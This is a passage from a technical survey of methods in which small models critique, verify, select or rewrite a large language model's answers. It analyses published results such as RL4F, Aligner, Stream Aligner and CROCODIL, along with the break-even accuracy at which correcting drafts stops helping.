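With p = 0.2, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, this is only 50%. Sampling more answers doesn't raise it, because extra attempts only make the verifier more likely to accept something. 0.2 is also optimistic for some tasks, such as the medical image questions in Jin and colleagues' study.

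A critic can help without producing or even knowing the right answer. If a draft leaves out a required word, the critic only has to point out that "mug" is missing. But the generator has to understand the feedback, act on it and leave the rest of the draft intact, so the result is limited by how well the generator uses advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) accounts for this limit when training the critic. It rewards feedback only if the feedback names a real weakness, the generator follows it, and the revision improves in that respect. This excludes accurate critiques that the generator can't act on and improvements unrelated to the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) also rewards critiques for the revisions they produce, but it doesn't train the generator to use them, which it lists as a limitation.

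### A critic for GPT-3

In an early example of a small critic for a very large generator, *RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to criticize answers from GPT-3, which is about 227 times as large. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. It then trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase its reward. The critic commented on a draft, GPT-3, whose weights stayed fixed, revised the draft, and the critic's reward depended on how close the revision came to a reference answer.

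One task was to put a list of 3 to 12 words in alphabetical order. This doesn't require a language model, but it is easy to score.

| Feedback to GPT-3 | Lists in the right order (%) |
|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 63.7 |
| Critic trained only by imitation | 38.9 |
| The fixed sentence "Improve the answer." | 65.9 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1 |
| Correct feedback | 75.9 |

The finished critic improved on the first draft by 2.4 points, but on the fixed sentence by only 0.2, or two lists in a test set of 1,000. The critic did better over several rounds, where it led to as many as seven further corrections. The fixed sentence gained nothing from the extra rounds and sometimes made GPT-3 scramble a list that was already correct.

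The imitation-trained critic lowered the score by almost 25 points. It had learned from errors that a program inserted into sorted lists, and these didn't resemble GPT-3's errors. So advice can do as much damage as rewriting. In the last row, GPT-3 still got about a quarter of the lists wrong when the feedback was correct, so the generator also limits how much advice can help.

On the other two tasks, Akyürek and colleagues scored revisions by their word overlap with reference texts (ROUGE-1, out of 100). For plans of everyday activities, the score was 15.8 with the fixed sentence, 22.1 with the critic and 40.7 with feedback from people. For summaries, it was 54.3, 55.1 and 58.3. So the critic closed a quarter of the gap to human feedback on plans and a fifth of it on summaries. This measure favours the critic because its training reward was also based on ROUGE, but scores on BLEURT, a learned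 similarity measure not used in the reward, improved on both tasks too.

Akyürek and colleagues found that only the largest GPT-3 could make use of critiques at all. Much smaller generators can do so now.

### Training a verifier to find the flaw

It is easy to train a model to judge whether an answer is wrong, because a list of correct final answers provides the labels. But the list doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, which a critic has to explain. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get this information from the verifier itself. A model that can't find the flaw on its own often can when given a reference solution, because it then only has to compare two texts.

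The method uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher reads the problem, the generator's attempt and the reference solution. The student reads only the problem and the attempt, so it can work without reference solutions after training. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its next-word probabilities closer to the teacher's. A second term in the training objective rewards the student for correct verdicts.

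Fine-tuning the student on feedback written by the teacher brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the training data, which contains only the teacher's text. In use, the student has to continue from its own text, and once that departs from what the teacher would have written, it no longer resembles what the student was trained on.

In the tests, the small model is a verifier that both selects and advises. If it rejects an answer, the generator uses its feedback to revise the answer, until the verifier accepts or 20 rounds have passed. The generator was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The main test used about 150 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. With an untrained copy of itself as verifier, the generator reached 20.6%. It reached 27.4% with a trained 8B verifier, 26.4% with a trained 4B verifier, and 21.7% with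 a trained 1.7B verifier, which was about the same as with the untrained 8B model.

Halving the verifier's size reduced the gain only slightly, but most of the gain was gone by the time the verifier was about a fifth of the generator's size. These results therefore don't support using a verifier on hard mathematics at the hundredfold size ratios in the experiments with GPT-3. Wu and Raghunathan also point out that the 8B generator with its trained 8B verifier beat Qwen3-32B, which scored 17.8%. But the larger model had one attempt at each problem, while the smaller one had up to 20 revisions.

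Wu and Raghunathan also measured the value of advice separately from that of the verdict. They replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones, so that the generator revised only wrong answers, and varied the feedback. Feedback from the untrained 8B model added 5.2 points over a bare notice that the solution seemed incorrect, and training the verifier added another 3.2. Telling the generator what is wrong therefore helps more than telling it only that the answer is wrong. Because the true verdicts act as an oracle gate, these figures exclude any harm from revising right answers.

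Wu and Raghunathan also compared advising with selecting, giving the generator the same number of attempts in each. Advising worked better for the original Qwen3-8B, but selecting worked better for a version that had undergone further reinforcement learning on its first answers alone. They attribute this to that version never having learned to use feedback. When they then trained it to revise with the verifier's feedback, advising again worked better. This is the clearest evidence that a critic's value depends on how well the generator uses advice, not just on the generator's general ability. Someone who can't train the generator has to work with its existing ability to use advice.

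*RefCritic* (2025) also used its critics both to advise and to select, though they have 14 billion parameters and so aren't small. Accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition rose by 6.8% and 7.2% when the critics advised. When they filtered candidate answers instead, the gain grew as the number of candidates increased from 8 to 64.

### Advice written in advance

A critic normally reads each draft, and the generator then writes a second answer. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, avoid both steps by preparing the advice beforehand. They collected wrong answers from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini critique each one and label the type of mistake. They then put critiques of the most common mistakes into the prompt of a larger Qwen2.5 model as worked examples.

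The larger model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 59.2% across five sets of mathematics problems using this method, compared with 56.3% using five ordinary worked examples and 59.0% using a majority vote among five sampled answers. The method is barely more accurate than voting, but it needs one generation instead of five. With the 32B model on one of the problem sets, it used 3,768 tokens (pieces of text) per question, while voting used 4,814.

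The method works because models in the same family make similar kinds of mistakes at different sizes. This similarity also makes a small model from the generator's family a worse verifier, as Lu and colleagues found. In this method, the small models only supply the mistakes and GPT-4o-mini explains them, so the result isn't evidence that a small model can give good advice.

### Accept, reject or defer

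In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) let a verifier accept an answer, reject it, or send it to a stronger and more expensive check, such as a person. The verifier gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. They assume at first that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right.

Take the price of one strong check as 1. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and B the cost of rejecting a right one. The best choice for an answer with score w then has an expected cost of

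min{ 1, A(1 − w), B·w }

The three terms are the losses from deferring, accepting and rejecting. If A is 10 and B is 5, accepting has the smallest loss when w is above 0.9, rejecting has the smallest loss when w is below 0.2, and anything in between should go to the strong check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when scores are calibrated, at least one best policy always has this form, with an upper and a lower threshold.

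A useful verifier needs both calibration and what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning scores that are often close to 0 or 1. If the generator is right 80% of the time, a verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example above, it would send everything to the strong check, and it would be no better than chance at picking the best of several candidates. Calibration is still necessary because a sharp verifier without it could be confident and wrong.

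The practical algorithm doesn't assume that the verifier's scores are calibrated. The user sets limits on the two error rates, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results from the strong check come in. It also sends a few confidently scored answers to the strong check at random, because otherwise it couldn't detect when the verifier had become confidently wrong.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4×4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program with the solution served as the strong check. Using the strong check on every move solved 44.2% of the puzzles. The two-threshold policy solved 43.1% with 46% fewer strong checks, and using only DeepSeek-Chat's scores solved 33.6%. On mathematics problems, the policy avoided fewer strong checks at the hardest level, where the average scores of right and wrong answers differed by 0.37, than at an easy level,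 where they differed by 0.57.

In this work, a "weak" verifier takes fewer resources and is less reliable than the strong check. The tests used DeepSeek-Chat, a large model, as the weak verifier, so they don't show that a small verifier's scores would be sharp enough. The policy applies to a verifier of any size, but a poor one will save few strong checks.

### Checking one step at a time

Choosing among complete answers works badly when the answers are long. Suppose a generator gets each step of a 20-step solution right with probability 0.5, as long as the earlier steps are right. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so a pool of a hundred candidates will almost certainly not contain a correct one. If a perfect verifier checks each step instead, the generator can retry a wrong step before building on it, and a full solution takes about 40 attempted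 steps on average.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, turn this idea into a theorem about verifiers that have to be learned. They call a generator α-good on a problem if, after any correct partial solution it produces, its next step is correct with probability at least α. Such a generator may write a fully right L-step answer with a probability of only α^L. The guarantee covers a system that retries each step until the learned verifier accepts one, and replies "I don't know" if it runs out of tries. Training succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, and then

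P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

P(wrong answer) ≤ ε_s

Here γ is the share of problems on which the generator is α-good. ε_s is an upper bound on how often the verifier accepts a wrong step while working on a problem, and ε_c is an upper bound on how often it rejects a right one. With one generator, each step is allowed about (1/α)·ln(L/δ) tries, which is 16 in the 20-step example with δ at 0.01.

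When a verifier rejects a right step, the result is usually just another try, but a wrong step it accepts stays in the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a verifier accepts 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. In the 20-step example, 90% of the steps it accepts are right, but only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of finished solutions are. To get 90% of solutions right, it would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong steps.

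The theorem depends on strong assumptions. At least one of the verifiers that training can choose from must be perfect, and a small network may not be capable of perfect verification. Training also requires correct labels for individual steps, although a full collection of correct solutions can sometimes supply them. It must be possible to judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. A "correct" step must also make progress as well as be true, since otherwise a solution could consist of valid steps that lead nowhere. Balcan and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how closely a real small verifier can meet these conditions.

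They also prove that records of a perfect verifier can be poor training material, because a learner's own wrong rejections can push the generator into behaviour that never appears in those records. Wu and Raghunathan's failed attempt at plain imitation is consistent with this. In both cases, the remedy is to train the verifier on situations that its own output creates.

### Matching the role to the errors

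Developers can measure each limit on a few hundred tasks with known answers before training a small model. For each kind of error, the table lists the role to try first and the measurement that could rule out that role.

| What goes wrong | Role to try first | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The draft breaks a requirement that code can check, such as length or required terms | Rewriting, only for drafts that fail the check | Whether rewrites pass the check and keep the meaning |
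| The draft has one local slip and is otherwise right | Rewriting | How often a small model can redo the faulty part, and how many right drafts it spoils |
| The generator is right on some attempts and wrong on others | Selecting | The share of tasks with a right answer among, say, ten attempts, and whether a small model scores it highest |
| Long answers fail at one step among many | Selecting step by step | How often a small model accepts a wrong step |
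| Every attempt fails, but a reader can point to the flaw | Advising | The generator's score when people give it correct feedback |
| The generator lacks a fact | None without a reliable source; with one, rewriting | Whether the source contains the fact |

If more than one role passes, the choice can depend on how many answers each needs from the large model. Rewriting needs one, advising needs at least two, and selecting needs one per candidate. If a small model's scores hardly differ between right and wrong answers, it shouldn't select answers or decide which drafts to change. Those cases need a stronger check or the large model's own answer.

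## Training a small corrector to change only what is wrong

A corrector that rewrites drafts should repair bad ones and return good ones unchanged. Welleck and colleagues trained theirs only on repairs, with no examples of drafts that should be left alone. They favored targets similar to the drafts, but this could at most keep the changes small. Later methods train correctors more directly to avoid unnecessary changes, using examples of drafts copied unchanged, corrections from careful editors, or a penalty for large edits.

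### Copying first, then correcting

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained correctors to make chatbots' answers more helpful and less harmful. Their procedure needs no value function or reinforcement learning.

1. They collected 27,000 questions from public datasets and from conversations that chatbot users had shared.
2. Eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answered the questions. After filtering, this left 57,000 pairs of a question and a draft.
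3. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and paid annotators corrected the drafts, which gave about 50,000 sets of question, draft and correction.
4. The small model trained on part of this data with the draft itself as the target, so it learned to copy.
5. Starting from that copying model, it trained on the corrections.

The small model starts as a pretrained Gemma-2B or Llama2 model. After the copying stage, it mainly has to learn where a correction differs from the draft. Ji and colleagues compare this to residual networks, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds a change to its input instead of computing a new output from scratch.

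In tests with copying stages that used 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data, copying first improved the corrected answers. The best amount is unclear. The paper puts it at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, but the largest stage tested, half of the dataset, used only about 25,000. The tests measured the overall quality of the answers, so they don't show how often the copying stage prevented needless changes to good drafts.

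The editing models, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat, were also instructed to make as few changes as possible, to neutralize harmful content without writing a new answer, and to leave harmless drafts unchanged. The corrector's training targets therefore shared much of their wording with the drafts they were edited from. Welleck and colleagues had to search for such pairs among separate attempts at the same problem.

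### The loss and the bound behind it

As before, x is the question and y₀ the draft. If y_c is the correction, the loss is the one that Welleck and colleagues used, averaged over the new training examples:

L(θ) = −E[ log pθ(y_c | y₀, x) ]

During the copying stage, y₀ takes the place of y_c.

Ji and colleagues derive this loss from a broader goal, which is for the generator and corrector together to produce y_c with high probability. That probability is the same sum over possible drafts, here written y_k, as in the 2022 method:

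p(y_c|x) = Σ p₀(y_k|x) · pθ(y_c|y_k, x) ≥ p₀(y₀|x) · pθ(y_c|y₀, x)

None of the terms can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and the right-hand side is the term for the draft in the training example. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log p(y_c|x) ≤ −log pθ(y_c|y₀, x) − log p₀(y₀|x)

The last term depends only on the generator, which stays fixed, so minimizing the loss lowers an upper bound on the quantity that Ji and colleagues want to reduce.

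Suppose the generator writes draft A 30% of the time and draft B 20% of the time, and the corrector turns A into y_c with probability 0.5 and B into y_c with probability 0.4. The probability of getting y_c through either draft is then 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. The bound counts only draft A, so it guarantees only 0.15.

For real text, the bound guarantees almost nothing. If a draft has 100 tokens and the generator gave each one a probability of 0.5, then p₀(y₀|x) is about 10⁻³⁰. The bound also requires a generator that could plausibly have written the training drafts, but Ji and colleagues used their correctors with five generators that had written none of them. Evidence that the loss works therefore has to come from experiments.

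### Results on eleven generators

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each on 11 generators without retraining. GPT-4 and crowdworkers compared each corrected answer with its draft. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the reported percentage is a net win rate:

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws) × 100

A net win rate of 20% could mean that the corrector improved 20% of the answers and left the rest alone, or that it improved 60% and made 40% worse.

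Two of the tests use dialogue. In E-Dialogue, people describe emotional situations, and in DialogSum, the task is to summarize conversations. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA contain questions that invite harmful answers, and TruthfulQA checks for common false beliefs. The last two columns show how much the 7B corrector's results varied.

| Test | 2B, average | 7B, average | 13B, average | 7B, lowest | 7B, highest |
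|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Dialogue, empathy | 66.6 | 82.5 | 85.6 | 25.6 (GPT-3.5) | 99.4 (Alpaca-7B) |
| DialogSum, reasoning | 36.4 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 6.2 (GPT-4) | 98.8 (Llama2-7B-Chat) |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 17.0 | 27.6 | 22.4 | 5.2 (Llama2-70B-Chat) | 58.4 (Claude 2) |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 19.7 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 2.4 (Llama2-70B-Chat) | 55.9 (Vicuna-33B) |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 18.8 | 16.1 | 17.9 | −6.6 (Llama2-70B-Chat) | 69.4 (Claude 2) |
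| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 23.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 4.1 (Llama2-70B-Chat) | 70.7 (Alpaca-7B) |
| TruthfulQA, reliability | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 (GPT-4) | 11.8 (Alpaca-7B) |

Ji and colleagues give two different averages for the 7B corrector's effect on helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results. The first matches the mean of the two dialogue tests (82.5 and 55.2), and the second matches the mean helpfulness on the two safety tests (27.6 and 16.1). The 21.9% figure is the better guide to how much more helpful the corrector makes answers to risky questions. Neither figure covers ordinary requests for information. The average for harmlessness, calculated the same way, is 23.8%, although the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives 22.8%.

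The corrector's benefit also varies widely between generators, which an average doesn't show. On BeaverTails, the 7B corrector's net win rate for harmlessness was 47.0% with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 2.4% with Llama2-70B-Chat, which had a lot. The generator's size doesn't explain this, since the figure was 55.9% for Vicuna-33B and only 7.4% for Llama2-7B-Chat. A corrector has less to fix when the generator has already been trained for the same goal.

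On HarmfulQA, the 7B corrector made answers from Llama2-70B-Chat, Llama2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-33B less helpful, and all three correctors slightly lowered GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA. Many answers can get worse even when the net win rate is positive. With no draws, a net win rate of 2.4% would mean that 51.2% of answers got better and 48.8% got worse. The instructions for GPT-4 as judge discouraged draws.

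The corrector's size mattered mainly on the dialogue tests. On summaries of conversations, the average rose from 36.4% with the 2B corrector to 59.8% with the 13B corrector. On the safety tests, the 2B corrector did nearly as well as the larger ones and scored highest of the three for helpfulness on HarmfulQA.

Many of the corrections were large. With Claude 2, the corrected answers were on average more than three times as long as the drafts, and with GPT-4 they were 60% longer. GPT-4 often refused in a single sentence, and the corrector added explanations and warnings. Claude 2's answers had the largest helpfulness gains on both safety tests, so the judges may have rewarded length. But length can't explain all of the improvement, because Alpaca-7B's answers also improved and stayed about the same length.

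One printed example shows a correction that a careful editor would not have made. A user is proud of having built a shelf from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat's draft congratulates the user and offers help with any concerns about the shelf's stability. The 13B corrector keeps the congratulations, removes the mention of stability, states that the shelf will surely be sturdy, and adds a rambling final sentence about offering encouragement. Yet the corrector's net win rate on this generator's dialogue answers was 94.6%, so the judges must have preferred nearly all of the corrected answers.

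GPT-4 judged the answers and also wrote most of the corrections, so it may have favoured its own style. As a check, people compared the 2B corrector's answers with the drafts of four generators without knowing which was which. The net win rates from their judgments were within four points of those from GPT-4's. GPT-4's bias toward its own style therefore probably did not produce the gains alone, although people may also prefer longer and warmer answers.

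AlpacaEval is a public leaderboard where a language model compares answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. Adding the 2B corrector to GPT-4 Turbo raised its length-adjusted win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, above GPT-4 Omni's 57.5%. Ji and colleagues label the corrector's result a community report, so it carries less weight than their own experiments.

### The corrections came from stronger editors

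Welleck and colleagues trained their corrector on samples that a program had scored, while Ji and colleagues trained theirs on corrections from people and much larger models. GPT-4 wrote 43.19% of the corrections, people wrote 27.10% and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote 6.69%. The other 23% is unaccounted for but may be drafts that needed no change, since Ji and colleagues kept drafts that already met their principles.

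The small model therefore learns to edit as stronger models do. Those models were also given a list of rules and a critique of how the draft broke them, while the corrector in use sees only the question and the draft. Training teaches the corrector, which has 2 billion parameters, to make the same kind of edits without that guidance and with little compute.

This affects how to interpret the results with GPT-4. A corrector trained largely on GPT-4's edits can improve GPT-4's answers without any information that GPT-4 lacks. GPT-4 wrote the training corrections under explicit instructions to remove harmful content, but it wrote the test drafts without those instructions. The corrector may simply apply the standards that GPT-4 would apply if instructed to.

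Ji and colleagues came close to testing this when they had generators critique and revise their own answers. Self-critique raised GPT-4's helpfulness more than the 7B corrector did (26.6% versus 17.5%), but raised its harmlessness less (15.3% versus 26.9%). The self-critique prompts may not have contained the same rules as the editing prompts, so the harmlessness gap could come from the instructions.

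Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B directly on their data and compared it with the original Alpaca-7B plus a corrector trained on the same data. The model with the corrector was ahead by 23.1% on helpfulness but by only 0.4% on harmlessness. As with toxicity in the 2022 experiments, most of the safety benefit came from the training examples, whichever model learned from them.

The owner of a generator can also train it on the corrector's output. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a 70B model on answers revised by their 13B corrector, its harmlessness rose by 61.6% and its helpfulness by 8.2%.

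Such a corrector is still usable despite its reliance on stronger editors, but that reliance matters when judging the claim. If the best available editor is no better than the generator, the corrector learns less from the same training method. For requirements such as a publisher's house style, people can write the corrections, and the small model then supplies something the generator may never have learned.

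### How the corrector sets the size of an edit

Ji and colleagues also looked for a signal inside the 7B corrector that determines how much it changes an answer. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team recorded the corrector's activations as it processed the original answers and its own corrections. From the differences, they calculated a single direction that separates copying from correcting.

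Ji and colleagues then measured how strongly each layer's activations pointed in this direction during the first 20 output tokens. They show one question where the corrector rewrote the draft and another where it mostly copied it, and the measurements differed mainly in the early layers. They conclude that the early layers set the amount of correction based on the draft's quality, and that the middle and late layers carry it out.

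Two printed examples are weak evidence about where this happens, but a further experiment gives stronger evidence that the direction matters. Ji and colleagues added different multiples of the direction to the corrector's activations and counted how many tokens had to change to turn the draft into the output. The number of changes, relative to the draft's length, rose almost linearly with the multiple (R² ≈ 0.93), as the output went from a near-copy of the draft to an extensive rewrite.

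In principle, this gives a developer a way to make a trained corrector more cautious. But Ji and colleagues measured only how much the output changed, so a lower setting might prevent useful changes as often as harmful ones.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

A corrector that waits for the finished draft can't stop an early mistake from affecting everything after it. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, therefore correct each sentence before the generator writes the next one:

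1. The generator writes one sentence, given the question and the answer so far.
2. The corrector copies or rewrites that sentence.
3. The system adds the result to the answer, and the generator continues from there.

The loss has the same form as before, but the corrector also reads the earlier part of the answer, and the target is a single sentence. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote the training corrections under instructions to "rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." This is looser than fixing only mistakes, so the corrector also learns to change sentences that have nothing wrong with them.

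With Llama2-70B-Chat as the generator and GPT-4 as the judge, a 2B corrector raised helpfulness by up to 41.2% and harmlessness by up to 36.0%. These figures favour the method because they are the best results across different numbers of corrected sentences. The results section also gives the helpfulness gain as 76.1%, so its size is uncertain. An 8B corrector improved Llama3-70B-Instruct's results on mathematics problems by 3.5%.

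The corrector's size mattered little in mathematics. Lou and colleagues replaced the 8B corrector with one trained from the 70B generator, and after 15 corrected sentences the gain was 3.6%. A few more corrections raised it to 4.1%. This is consistent with their claim that the corrector only has to put the generator back on course, after which the generator relies mostly on its own ability.

As the number of corrected sentences grew, harmlessness kept rising, but helpfulness eventually fell because the answers became wordy. Correcting more sentences also gives the corrector more chances to do harm. If it spoils 2% of good sentences, it spoils at least one sentence in 18% of flawless ten-sentence answers, and the generator then builds on the mistake. The generator must also be able to continue from text it didn't write, which some paid services don't allow.

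### Reweighting the generator's words

Another way to limit a small model's changes is to let it choose only from words that the generator proposes. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, call this design the Residual Alignment Model. It produces no draft to rewrite. The small model adjusts the generator's choices while the answer is being written, according to

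P(y|x) ∝ P_M(y|x) · Q_θ(y|x)

Here P_M is the generator's probability for answer y and Q_θ is the small model's. At each step, the generator proposes several likely tokens. The small model gives each a weight, and the system samples one according to those weights.

Suppose the generator gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each token gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.02. Dividing these products by their sum gives final probabilities of about 0.38, 0.56 and 0.06, so the second token becomes the most likely. A token that isn't among the generator's candidates can't appear in the output.

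The small model's loss is

−E[ log Q_θ(y|x) ] + α · E[ log Q_θ(y′|x) ]

where y is a desired answer from the training data and y′ is one from the generator. Minimizing the loss makes desired answers more probable and the generator's usual answers less probable. The constant α controls how much the second part counts. For preference data, where people have marked one of two answers as better, the rejected answer serves as y′.

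Liu and colleagues add a safeguard for small models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. If the small model's prediction for the next token is too far from the generator's, the system uses the generator's choice. The small model can therefore change the output only where the two predictions are already close.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained rewriting correctors, following Ji and colleagues. The correctors had 1 billion parameters for an 8B Llama generator and 3 billion for a 14B Qwen generator. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.

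| Task and generator | Generator alone | Small model alone | With rewriting corrector | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, 8B | 8.64 | 1.40 | 2.82 | 10.57 |
| General questions, 14B | 17.50 | 11.65 | 9.31 | 17.86 |
| Summaries, 8B | 70.09 | 39.32 | 45.36 | 71.80 |
| Summaries, 14B | 66.89 | 57.03 | 56.48 | 71.56 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | 68.03 | 56.09 | 55.31 | 72.22 |
| Helpfulness, 14B | 74.53 | 62.79 | 60.06 | 75.39 |

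In all six rows, the rewriting corrector made the generator's answers worse and brought the score close to what the small model achieved alone. Rewriting carries this risk on tasks where the generator writes better than the corrector. However, a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the rewritten summaries for the 14B generator above the drafts. Reweighting improved every row, though two of the gains were under one point.

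Liu and colleagues blame the small models' limited ability and a mismatch between the training drafts and the drafts corrected in use. For the helpfulness task, the corrector trained on answers that people had rejected, but then had to correct the generator's ordinary answers. The mismatch can't fully explain the other rows, because the training drafts for general questions and summaries came from the generator itself, before it was fully fine-tuned.

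The training targets may be a better explanation. In all of these datasets, the desired answer was written separately from the draft, whereas Ji and colleagues' editors revised the draft itself. Training on separately written answers does little to reward copying, so the corrector learns to write a new answer. Ji and colleagues also reported gains with ordinary preference data, but with the much weaker Alpaca-7B as the generator. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of target using the same generator and corrector.

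Reweighting also lets the first word reach the user almost immediately, while a rewriting corrector has to wait for the whole draft. But both models must use the same set of tokens, and the small one must take part in every step, which rules out most closed generators.

### Rewarding small edits

None of these methods measures the size of an edit during training, but *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) does so for computer code. Its small model, Olmo3 7B, makes a requested change to a working function written by another model. This task differs from repairing a wrong draft, but both require changing one thing and leaving the rest alone.

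First, five models wrote the same functions from open-source projects, then edited their own versions and one another's. Four of the five, all with openly available weights, changed other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, but only seven of these differences were statistically significant. Olmo3 7B made the largest edits overall, and in one case it renamed a variable that had nothing to do with the request.

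Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B with reinforcement learning on 355 editing tasks. The model attempts each task eight times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable. The reward is the product of two scores:

R = R_sim × R_exec

R_sim = 1 / (1 + 0.33 · D_m/D_h)

R_exec = 0.2b + 0.4p_pre + 0.4p_post

D_m measures the model's edit as the number of changed characters plus one, multiplied by the number of changed lines plus one. D_h is the same measure for a human developer's edit. In the second score, b is 1 if the code builds and 0 if it doesn't, p_pre is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p_post is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

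A correct edit of the same size as the developer's earns 1/1.33 ≈ 0.75. An edit that doesn't build can't pass any tests, so it earns nothing however small it is. But under this formula, leaving the code unchanged can earn more than fixing it correctly. If the unchanged code still builds and passes its old tests, returning it earns about 0.6, while a fully correct edit with 50% more changed characters and lines than the developer's earns only 0.57.

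The evaluation used code from other projects. In the table, edit size is scaled for each task so that 0 is the smallest edit made by any of seven editors and 1 is the largest. A task counts as passed only if the edited code passes every test. The last column shows the results when the model that wrote the code also edited it.

| Writer of the code | Edit size, before training | Edit size, after | Tasks passed, before (%) | Tasks passed, after (%) | Writer as editor (%) |
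|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 | 0.20 | 16.92 | 19.07 | 66.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.22 | 16.23 | 18.42 | 64.47 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.24 | 20.00 | 25.33 | 42.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 12.36 | 20.85 | 57.14 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 | 0.21 | 24.05 | 20.25 | 24.05 |

Edits became much smaller, and the pass rate rose on all the code that other models had written. It fell on Olmo3 7B's own code, but by only three tasks out of 79. Asking the untrained model to change as little as possible had no consistent effect on either measure.

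The improvement is smaller when measured in changed characters. On Qwen3.5's code, the average edit fell from 413 characters to 233. Among tasks that the model passed both before and after training, it fell only from 93 to 74, and on Olmo3.1 32B's code it rose slightly, from 94 to 96. Much of the overall reduction therefore came from tasks where at least one of the edits failed. Making a failed edit smaller makes it easier for a person to review, but doesn't fix the code.

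A penalty on edit size can discourage necessary changes as well as needless ones. The trained model returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. These were all failures because Zhong and colleagues had removed every task where the original code already passed the new tests. One task required replacing one error type with another throughout a function. The model made this simple substitution before training, but afterwards it kept the old type and made an unrelated change.

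Even after training, the small editor passed far fewer tasks than the larger models. Qwen3.5 passed 66% of the tasks on its own code, while the trained Olmo3 7B passed 19%, so anyone with access to Qwen3.5 would do better to use it for the edit.

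## Deciding when to let the corrector change an answer

Even a carefully trained corrector spoils some correct drafts, so its user has to decide which drafts it may change. If the generator is usually right, a corrector can lower the score even when it fixes a much larger share of the wrong drafts than it spoils of the correct ones, because there are more correct drafts to spoil.

### The break-even accuracy

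As before, a is the generator's accuracy, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. Correcting every draft gives a score of a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r. Subtracting a, the score without a corrector, leaves the change:

(1 − a)r − ad

This is zero when

a = r / (r + d)

which is the break-even accuracy. Correcting everything helps a generator below this level and harms one above it. Put another way, r/d has to exceed a/(1 − a), the number of right drafts for each wrong one. A generator that is right 90% of the time writes nine right drafts for each wrong one, so r must be more than nine times d.

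Welleck and colleagues don't report r or d for their arithmetic tests, so the rates below are calculated from their published scores for equal-sized models. Correcting only the wrong drafts raised the Multitask score from 49.02 to 78.24, so r = (78.24 − 49.02)/(100 − 49.02) ≈ 57%. Correcting every draft gave a score of 73.53. The corrector made one pass and always chose its most probable next token, so it treated each wrong draft the same way in both runs. The lower score therefore comes from right drafts that it spoiled, and d = (78.24 − 73.53)/49.02 ≈ 9.6%.

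| Test | Generator accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60% | 98% | 1.4% | 99% |
| Multitask | 49% | 57% | 9.6% | 86% |
| GSM | 9% | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On GSM, the corrector was twice as likely to spoil a right draft as to repair a wrong one. It still more than doubled the score, because there were almost 11 wrong drafts for each right one. At the same rates, it would have lowered the accuracy of a generator that was right 40% of the time. It isn't surprising that the corrector spoiled right drafts so often, since it had trained only on repairing wrong ones.

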